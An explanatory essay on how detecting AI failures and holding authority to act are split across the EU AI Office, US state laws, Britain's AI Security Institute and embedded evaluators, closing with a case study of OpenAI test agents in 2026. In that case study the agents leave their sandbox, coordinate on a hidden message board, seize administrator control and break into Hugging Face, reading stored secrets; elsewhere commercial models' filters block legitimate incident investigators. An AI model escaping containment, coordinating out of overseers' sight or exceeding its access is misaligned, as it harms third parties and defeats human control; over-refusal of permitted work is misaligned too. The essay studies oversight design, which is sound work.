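# Split decision rights in the oversight of globally deployed AI models

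## Why detection and authority are separated, and what it can cost

Decision rights are split when the body that detects a problem is not the one with authority to act on it. Public oversight of cars, banks, medicines and aircraft has worked this way for decades, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because nobody planned otherwise. With AI models, the split often crosses a border. A company in one country trains and runs a model, people in dozens of other countries use it, and the first good evidence of harm may turn up in any of these places. How the rights are divided partly determines how long that evidence takes to reach someone who can stop the harm, how much of it is lost on the way, and who is blamed afterwards. The stakes are highest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, because a single one does many jobs for a very large number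 of people.

A decision right is the recognised authority to order or take an action, such as stopping a test, grounding an aircraft or withdrawing a model. The detecting body is the one that first has good evidence of a problem, and the acting body is the one that can lawfully or practically stop it. If a tenant in a block of flats feels the lift jolt between floors three mornings in a row, the tenant is the detecting body, but can only report the fault to the managing agent. The agent has never used the lift but is the acting body, because the agent has the key that takes it out of service. Legal authority and the practical means to act may also be held by different people, as when a court orders the lift shut but someone with a key has to switch it off. An emergency power is a right to act provisionally before, or without, the body that normally has the authority. The caretaker has such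 a power if allowed to switch the lift off overnight until the agent has looked at it.

### Four dates and three delays

The delays in a case are the gaps between four dates. Suppose a poison-information centre in Portugal finds that a popular AI model, when asked in Portuguese, gives a dose for a children's painkiller that is ten times the safe amount. Only the developer, in the United States, can change the model. The centre tells its national medicines agency, which spends a week working out who is responsible and then writes to the developer's general support address. The message waits there until someone passes it to the safety team.

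| Date | What it marks | Day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Some body first has good evidence of the problem | 0 |
| Arrival | The evidence reaches people at the acting body who can judge it | 12 |
| Decision | The acting body decides what to do | 15 |
| Effect | The decision changes what users get | 16 |

The transmission delay, from detection until the acting body knows, is 12 days. The decision delay is 3 days and the execution delay is 1. If fifty parents a day get the wrong dose, 800 get it after detection, 600 of them before the safety team learns of the problem. Halving the developer's decision delay would save a day and a half, while a direct line from the centre to the safety team that delivered the warning in two days would save ten.

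In real cases, detection comes after the first harm, often long after, so the total delay understates how long people were exposed. The two sides are most likely to dispute the date of arrival, because a letter can reach the developer without reaching anyone there who understands it. A decision to do nothing also counts as a decision and has a date. Some of the decision delay is necessary, because the safety team has to reproduce the error, and a developer that pulled its model after every complaint would also pull it over pranks and misunderstandings.

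### Blame-shifting and information loss

Blame-shifting occurs when each body says another should have warned or acted. In *Multilevel blame games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2019) coded whom policymakers blamed in public statements on three contested EU migration policies. They reasoned that officials would rather blame another level of government than their own, because they constantly meet colleagues at their own level and need their support. They also reasoned that whoever carries out a policy is the easiest to blame and has the most difficulty shifting that blame. A model combining both ideas fit the three cases better than either idea alone. When one body detects problems and another acts on them, the acting body is usually the one that carries out the policy, so it has a strong reason to dispute when it was told.

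Good evidence of blame-shifting is a pair of dated public statements in which each side names the other as the body that failed. A single accusation that the records support is accountability. Public statements don't show all blame avoidance, though. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish reactive blame avoidance, which follows a failure, from anticipatory blame avoidance, which precedes it. The anticipatory kind leaves traces in documents, such as a disclaimer in a contract or a memo written mainly to prove later that its writer gave a warning.

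Information loss means that evidence held by one body reaches the next late, incomplete, misread or not at all. Showing it requires a record of what the detecting body had on a given day and another of what the acting body received. The complaint "nobody told us" is not enough, because a body that was shifting blame would make the same complaint. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) found similar vagueness in the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its passage on management failure uses phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects that a reader who wants to prevent a repetition cannot tell who failed to share it, or therefore which office to redesign. Evidence of information loss has to name the holder, the intended recipient and the date.

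### The case for keeping them apart

The most familiar reason for separation is independence. People who would suffer from stopping something have a reason not to find out that it needs stopping. A developer that discovers a fault in its own model may lose customers, and an authority that discovers a fault in a product it approved has to admit a mistake. Thompson compares two American inquiries. The 11 September commission had ten members from the two parties and avoided singling out individuals; one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 consisted mostly of researchers and leaders of apolitical institutions, and it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. Two inquiries do not prove much, but they suggest that investigators can say more when they owe less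 to the people under investigation. Independence also had a drawback, since both commissions could only make recommendations, and many of the first one's had no effect.

A more ordinary reason for the separation is that detecting a fault and deciding what to do about it require different knowledge. In the invented example, noticing that the dose is wrong requires a pharmacist who reads Portuguese. Deciding whether to withdraw a model that millions of people rely on requires someone who understands everything else the model does, and an engineer who knows which change will fix the fault without breaking something else. Hardly any office could have all this expertise for every language and trade in which people use a frontier model.

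Separating detection from authority also limits power. Someone who can both declare a fault and shut the model down acts as accuser and judge, but under separation the accuser must convince somebody else first. This matters more as more people depend on a model, because the power to switch off a system that hospitals, newspapers and a government's opponents all use is tempting to abuse.

The political scientist Martin Landau went further and defended having several bodies do the same job. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot used the aircraft's other controls after something went wrong with the rudder. Landau observed that airliners are safe because they are full of parts that can stand in for one another, yet the accepted doctrine in public administration treated overlap between agencies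 as waste. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) follows the debate that Landau started and reprints the calculation behind it. If one system fails once in 100 times, two independent ones fail together once in 10,000 times, and three once in a million. In general, if *n* independent systems each fail with probability *p*, they all fail together with probability *p* to the power *n*.

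How much a second authority helps depends on how independent its misses are from those of the first. Suppose two authorities each miss one dangerous fault in 100, and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, such as reliance on the maker's own test data. Both then miss the same fault about once in 500 times, compared with once in 10,000 if their misses were independent. One authority alone would still miss five times as many faults as the two together. This fits a point that Doran credits to Jonathan Bendor, one of Landau's students, that overlapping systems need not be wholly independent to be worth having.

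A harder objection is that officials, unlike mechanical parts, might work less when they have a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a game-theoretic model in which agencies choose how hard to work. In Doran's summary, adding agencies made the whole more reliable only when each had a moderate chance of success and effort was not burdensome. Where the agencies already wanted what the legislature wanted, adding a second one could make things worse because each left the work to the other. Keeping the power to dismiss an agency and appoint a replacement improved reliability in the model.

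Landau's calculation also describes bodies working in parallel, where one success is enough. Detection can work this way, but acting on a warning takes a sequence of steps. Someone has to send the warning, someone has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. If any step fails, the response fails, so if each of the three steps works nine times in ten, the whole sequence works about 73 times in 100. Landau's argument is therefore a good reason to have many detecting bodies, but a much weaker reason to require several bodies to agree before anyone acts, because each added step tends to make the response less reliable.

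### What separation can cost

One danger of separating detection from authority is what Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson argues that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts what responsibility means, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and chose. In 2014, Thompson applied the problem to badly designed organisations, where those who knew about the defects may have lacked the power to fix them, and those with the power may not have known. This description also fits split decision rights. Each person has only a part in the decision, and nobody's part seems large enough to oblige them to take the next step. Thompson's remedy is to appoint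 named people to watch the structure itself and answer for it, though Thompson admits that this involves more people.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf examined German federalism and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In both, central decisions depended directly on the member governments, which had to agree unanimously or nearly so. If governments fail to agree when such a system is being founded, nothing happens and each goes its own way. Once the system is running and nobody can easily leave, failure to agree keeps the existing policy in force, however outdated, for as long as one member prefers it. Scharpf's main example was the common farm policy, which kept paying for surpluses that almost everyone deplored. Members may meanwhile have given up the right to act alone, which makes such systems, in Scharpf's words, "doubly vulnerable".

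Scharpf wrote about subsidies and investment programmes, which differ from emergencies, but the mechanism he described also applies wherever a harmful product is already in use, because a stalemate leaves it in use. It applies in a milder form to the composite procedure, an EU decision process in which national and EU bodies each take a step towards one final decision and a pause at any step delays the rest. One of the best arguments for emergency powers in the literature is Scharpf's view that joint systems work better when somebody could, if necessary, decide by majority or alone, even if they seldom do.

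*The Blame Game* (2011), by the public administration scholar Christopher Hood, argues that officials try to avoid blame before anything has gone wrong, and that this shapes how public bodies are built as well as what their spokesmen say. A review published by the LSE lists the main types of strategy as presentational, policy or operational, and agency. In agency strategies, officials arrange formal responsibility so that blame will fall elsewhere. If Hood is right, some splits between detection and authority exist because they suit the people on either side. An acting body that would rather not know about problems has little reason to set up a good channel for warnings, while a detecting body that mainly wants to protect itself from blame has reason to send so many that the serious ones are buried among the trivial. Both habits lengthen the transmission delay and lose information, even when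 nobody lies.

Hood also argues that blame can be useful because it can establish who was responsible, and later research gives this some support. *European Blame Games* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues, 2024) describes how national governments blamed Frontex, the EU's border agency, for deaths in the Mediterranean, while Frontex and the European Commission blamed the governments. No single culprit stood out in that case. Across the book's cases, however, blame tended to shift towards those who were responsible, because people publicly tested whether the accusations were plausible. To do this, outsiders must be able to find out who could have acted and when, and much of that record for an AI company is in its own logs.

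### Hosted models and downloadable weights

AI models reach people in two main ways, and neither is much like the sale of a kettle. If a kettle is faulty, an inspector in the country where it is sold can buy one, test it and have the rest taken off sale. The recall then proceeds one shop and one household at a time.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, directly or through a cloud company. Users send it questions over the internet and never hold the model itself. The developer can add a filter, swap in a corrected version or withdraw the model, and the change can reach every country within hours. Carrying out a decision, the slow part of a kettle recall, can therefore be quick. It may still be delayed because business customers have built products on an older version, or because careful companies release changes in stages in case a hurried fix breaks something else.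 The developer holds the practical power to act, so an authority abroad generally needs the developer to carry out its orders, whatever AI laws entitle it to demand. The authority may be able to block access on its own territory, but that does nothing for users elsewhere.

Because a hosted model is easy to change, evidence of a fault can also be lost. A faulty kettle can still be tested in a laboratory a year later, but once the developer has corrected a hosted model, the Portuguese centre can repeat its question and get a good answer. Unless the centre saved the earlier conversations, or the developer kept the old version and will let others test it, nobody outside the company can reproduce the fault or find out how widespread it was.

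The situation is reversed for models with downloadable weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it responds. Some developers publish these as files, which anyone with suitable computers can copy, run privately and train further. That further training may remove the model's safeguards. Investigators benefit because the faulty version stays available for testing, but nobody can recall it. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version, changes the licence and asks the sites that distribute the old files to remove them, copies already downloaded will keep working.

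If the model in the invented example had been of this kind, the developer could still have decided on day 15 and had corrected weights ready on day 16. A pharmacy chain running its own copy might have installed them that week, while a hobbyist's free medical chatbot might never have received them. The case would then have a separate effect date for each party running the model. The developer would not know who most of these parties were, and some copies would never be corrected.

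## Who can detect and who can act when a frontier model fails

When a hosted frontier model fails, public bodies depend on its developer to stop the failure, and often to learn of it. Among the public bodies that watch frontier models in the EU, the United States and Britain, only the European Commission can use an AI law to make a developer take a model off the market. It has had that power since 2 August 2026.

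The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and the distinction determines which authority is in charge. A model is the trained network. A system is a product that somebody builds on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company that develops either one and puts it on the market a "provider". A system is high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or if its purpose falls in one of eight sensitive fields, such as education or justice.

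| Where | Who learns of an incident, and by when | Who can order what |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The Commission can demand information and access, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| EU: a high-risk system that another company built on the model | The national authority where the incident occurred, within 2 to 15 days (most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028) | That authority can act against the system but not the model |
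| EU: the model developer's own system, or one inside a very large online platform | The AI Office, on the same terms if the system is high-risk | The AI Office can inspect, restrict or withdraw the system |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a public-safety authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Attorney General can sue for fines |
| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The Attorney General can sue for fines |
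| US federal government | The testing centre CAISI, through voluntary agreements; no deadline | CAISI cannot give a developer orders |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, through its own tests; no deadline | The institute can stop its own tests but cannot give a developer orders |
| Inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators, by agreement with the company | Only the company can act |

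### What developers must report in the EU

The Act's strictest duties for models fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Under *Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), these providers must report serious incidents, such as a death, and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must report to the Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate".

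The article sets no deadline in days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The law firm act legal lists them in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

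Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta signed none of it. A company that doesn't sign still has the duty in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it. But without the code's deadlines, the company and the Commission can disagree about how long a delay is "undue".

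These deadlines limit only part of the transmission delay, because they run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. In the invented case of the Portuguese poison-information centre, the warning about the painkiller dose took 12 days to reach the developer's safety team. If a child had died, the developer could have reported the death on day 22 and still met the deadline, counting from the day its safety team knew. If no child had yet come to harm, it would have had nothing to report. The code partly addresses the delay before the provider becomes aware. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories undertake to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies clear channels for reporting them.

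A first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows. It must also include any action the provider recommends the AI Office take, so the company under scrutiny makes the first proposal. The root cause analysis can come later. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years, which should preserve some evidence after a repair.

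Reporting duties are unclear for models that a developer has not yet released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Act legal, however, describes the code's reporting commitments as covering a model's entire life, so a signatory may have promised to report failures that the statute does not cover. This uncertainty is significant because developers tend to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

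### Warnings that don't depend on the developer

The Act also provides for warnings from a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90* (European Commission edition), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs votes from at least a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 of the 60 members.

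After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The article sets no deadline for this decision. The panel also cannot open a developer's logs by itself. To get information that only the company has, it must send the Commission a substantiated request, and the Commission decides whether to pass it on. The panel is useful mainly when the evidence is already public or one of its members has found it independently.

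A business that builds products on another company's model can also complain to the European Commission if it believes the provider has broken the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work in technology companies, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. Whistleblowers may be the most valuable of these sources, because they can see what happened before the company has decided how to describe it.

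### What the Commission can order

The European Commission will often start by requesting information. Under *Article 91*, it can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. It sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power took effect. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

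If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. This matters because a provider that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them.

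The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine, which Soares puts at a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Fines are slow by design, since a provider must have at least 21 days to comment in writing on the Commission's preliminary findings.

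The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight. This requirement could hinder action against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule, but it may not be much of an obstacle in practice, because providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a dangerous model suggests that they did so badly.

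Interim measures let the Commission act sooner, but they don't give anyone else the right to act if it delays. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and a national authority can only ask it to act. The measures also cover only the EU market.

### National authorities and the products built on models

Suppose the wrong painkiller dose came from an app that a Lisbon company had built on the American developer's model. If the app counted as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 73* would require the company to report a serious incident to the Portuguese market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products on sale. The company would normally have 15 days to report, but ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority would then have seven days to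 take appropriate measures and would have to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acted.

Under the same article, a provider investigating a failure must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could hide the cause. It doesn't need their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. The rule also gives the authorities a chance to ask for a copy of the faulty version first.

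The Portuguese authority could have the app withdrawn, but the model would remain available to every other company that had built on it. If the authority could not finish its investigation without more information about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have to supply what the Office considered relevant within 30 days. This is largely hypothetical for now because the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations by 12 or 16 months. They now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), so few reports will probably come through the national channel before then.

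If the dose came from the developer's own chatbot, Portugal would have less to decide. The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended by the Omnibus, gives the AI Office sole power to enforce the Act against systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and against AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and systems provided by police forces or banks. A national authority that suspects an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request, which the office must take into "utmost account". The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If nobody told the developer in the meantime, fifty wrong doses a day would reach about 6,000 parents before a reply was due.

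The amended article also requires the provider of a high-risk system in this group to report a serious incident to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The article has no express duty to inform the country where the harm occurred, although the AI Office must notify that country's authority before it restricts or withdraws the system there. For example, if an American developer had its legal representative in Dublin and its system injured someone in Lisbon, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority of the incident but would have no express duty to inform the Portuguese one.

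There are still good reasons for the change. A single office can build expertise in a handful of companies, and a developer with one chatbot no longer faces 27 authorities that may disagree. The AI Office has also gained strong investigative powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order that data be retained. However, the right of entry applies only to premises in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in California.

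AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that they complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office and could hinder timely intervention. One company may supply the model and another the agent. If the agent does damage, it can take an investigation to find out which company was at fault, but the authorities need to know that to decide which of them should investigate.

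### State reports and federal tests in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, but only California's SB 53 is in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law-enforcement or public-safety authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services the power to suspend a model.

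New York will have a shorter deadline. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The reports will go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General will again handle enforcement. Illinois has gone further on detection by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state law.

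All three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena consider far too narrow. Three of its four categories require that somebody has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Because all these conditions must be met, it is arguable whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A required report need contain little more than the date and a short summary, so a state office could receive one on time and still be unable to judge how serious the incident was.

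The federal government has more expertise than the states but less legislation in this field. Its testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. The department gave the centre its present name and role in June 2025, and asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Under these agreements, the centre can examine a model and warn the developer about it, but it can't block a release or compel a developer to share a model.

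The federal government may still act by other means. Arnold and Llerena expect it to take the lead whenever serious national-security concerns arise, as it did over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. They therefore find it even stranger that some state laws restrict what state agencies may share from developers' assessments of their internal models. In July 2026, Soares reported that American lawmakers were also proposing to require developers to include a mechanism for suspending or shutting down their models.

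### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's account of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Few regulators could have produced evidence of that quality, because most don't run such tests.

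The institute can stop its own tests if they go wrong. Otherwise it relies on cooperation, because no statute lets it demand a model, delay a release or order a repair. Other British regulators have legal powers over particular uses of AI, such as Ofcom's over online services, but they don't license or recall models. This does not look likely to change soon. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

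Voluntary access has advantages that a legal power might endanger. A developer may show a friendly tester an unfinished model months before release, when problems are easier to fix, but be much more guarded with an inspector who could ban it. However, the developer can also withhold voluntary access, and has the most reason to when it expects an unwelcome result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

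In late 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work much closer to their unreleased models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they misbehave. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

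OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks all year round. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner reports to a supervisor that can give the bank orders, while METR's staff can only persuade Anthropic or publish. Publication is a real sanction for a company that sells itself on safety. Working inside the company should cut the transmission delay to almost nothing, but it does little to shorten the decision delay if the company disagrees with the warning. If an outside authority had no other source, even a narrow redaction or a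 few weeks' delay in publication could matter a good deal.

### Where detection and power fail to meet

METR's staff at Anthropic and the Commission's evaluators can have much the same depth of access, but METR has it by invitation and the Commission by law. The Commission has far fewer people to use that access than its powers would suggest. An official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. McNeil said the office was adding another 38 people, but Soares, in a more detailed account, reported that these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

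To match METR's six people at each of the seven companies that Soares names as signatories of the safety chapter, the AI Office would need 42 people, more than its entire safety team. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 staff be supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Until it has about that many, the office will have to rely heavily on what developers choose to put in their reports.

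Elsewhere, evaluation bodies usually lack the power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one, and found that governments had given almost none of their evaluation bodies that power. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

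Sharing information across borders could connect the testers with the Commission. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they first sign confidentiality agreements with them. In principle, testers in London or San Francisco could also send evidence to the office in Brussels that can have a model withdrawn. But the British institute depends on developers' goodwill, and METR's staff work under terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to, so both have something to lose if they become known as the Commission's informants. The Commission can demand the same evidence directly from the developer, but only if it knows the evidence exists.

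## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and shut them out of its systems, but it did not know who was running them. Only OpenAI could stop the tests, and for several days it did not know its agents were responsible. Some of its staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways weeks earlier, so within OpenAI, too, the people who noticed such behavior were separate from those who decided what to do about it.

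The account of events inside OpenAI comes almost entirely from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. An outside inquiry examined how the agents behaved, but not what OpenAI's staff knew or how they responded.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

During training and testing, many of the agents were supposed to have no contact with each other and no access to the internet. In May, some began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that date, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the training continued.

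On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and worked out that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July.

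OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But responders had identified the board eight days before OpenAI opened the incident, and another team had seen it in May. This is unusually good evidence of information loss because it includes an approximate date, who held the information and who was meant to receive it. The leaders repaired a compromised server without realising that the agents had been coordinating against their instructions, and the repair happened to erase the agents' messages. The earliest of the restarted runs in the outside inquiry's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again three hours later.

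OpenAI has not named the team that saw the signs in May or said whom that team told. This makes it hard to tell which office to redesign, much the same difficulty that Thompson found in the report on the attacks of 11 September. OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ in how much fault they admit. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". The summary fits the facts better, since responders had a correct diagnosis on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Axios likewise reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

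### Two companies investigate the same break-in

The agents' first confirmed access to Hugging Face's internal data was early on Saturday 11 July. They spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to its reconstruction, quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and contacted law enforcement.

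Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an open-weight model on its own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

The disclosure did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face supposed that somebody had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model, and neither guess pointed to a developer's own test. According to DW, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue wrote after OpenAI came forward that his company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when anyone there noticed it. The disclosure was therefore vaguer than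 what Hugging Face suspected, and perhaps vaguer than what it could have proved. Asking the few labs with such models directly might have saved time, because it would have given OpenAI, which did not yet know its own agent was responsible, a reason to check.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had exposed any of its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it began shutting down the tests. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

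On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when their teams connected. It did not mention the contact of 17 July, which became public when OpenAI spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarised the talk and listed that contact under 16 July, the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, but the technical report dates it to 17 July. The accounts are compatible if the two contacts are treated as separate events. OpenAI first asked whether it was a victim, and three days later learned that it was the source.

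| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees the message board and forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI opens a security incident, whose leaders still do not know of the message board (5 July) | About 40 days |
| On-call staff advise that the test can continue (27 June) | Agents break into Hugging Face (11 July) | 14 days |
| First confirmed access to Hugging Face's internal data (11 July, 04:38 UTC) | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37 UTC) | 8 days 13 hours |
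| Hugging Face publishes its disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI connects it with its own agents (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI receives the alert that starts its investigation (19 July, 12:03 UTC) | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37 UTC) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the connection (20 July) | OpenAI goes public (21 July) | 1 day |

How long the evidence took to pass between the companies depends on when it is considered to have arrived. Someone at OpenAI knew of the disclosure by 17 July, but was asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. The evidence did not reach people who could connect it with the tests until 20 July, so four days from the disclosure is the fairer figure. Counted from Hugging Face's detection, the delay was five to seven days.

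Hugging Face's warning did not influence OpenAI's decision to stop the tests, because OpenAI acted on its own alert a day before it made the connection to Hugging Face. By then, an earlier stop would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face, which had already expelled the agents. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. Ending the tests on 17 July would probably have prevented this. After OpenAI's alert, the agents still read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, before anyone began stopping them.

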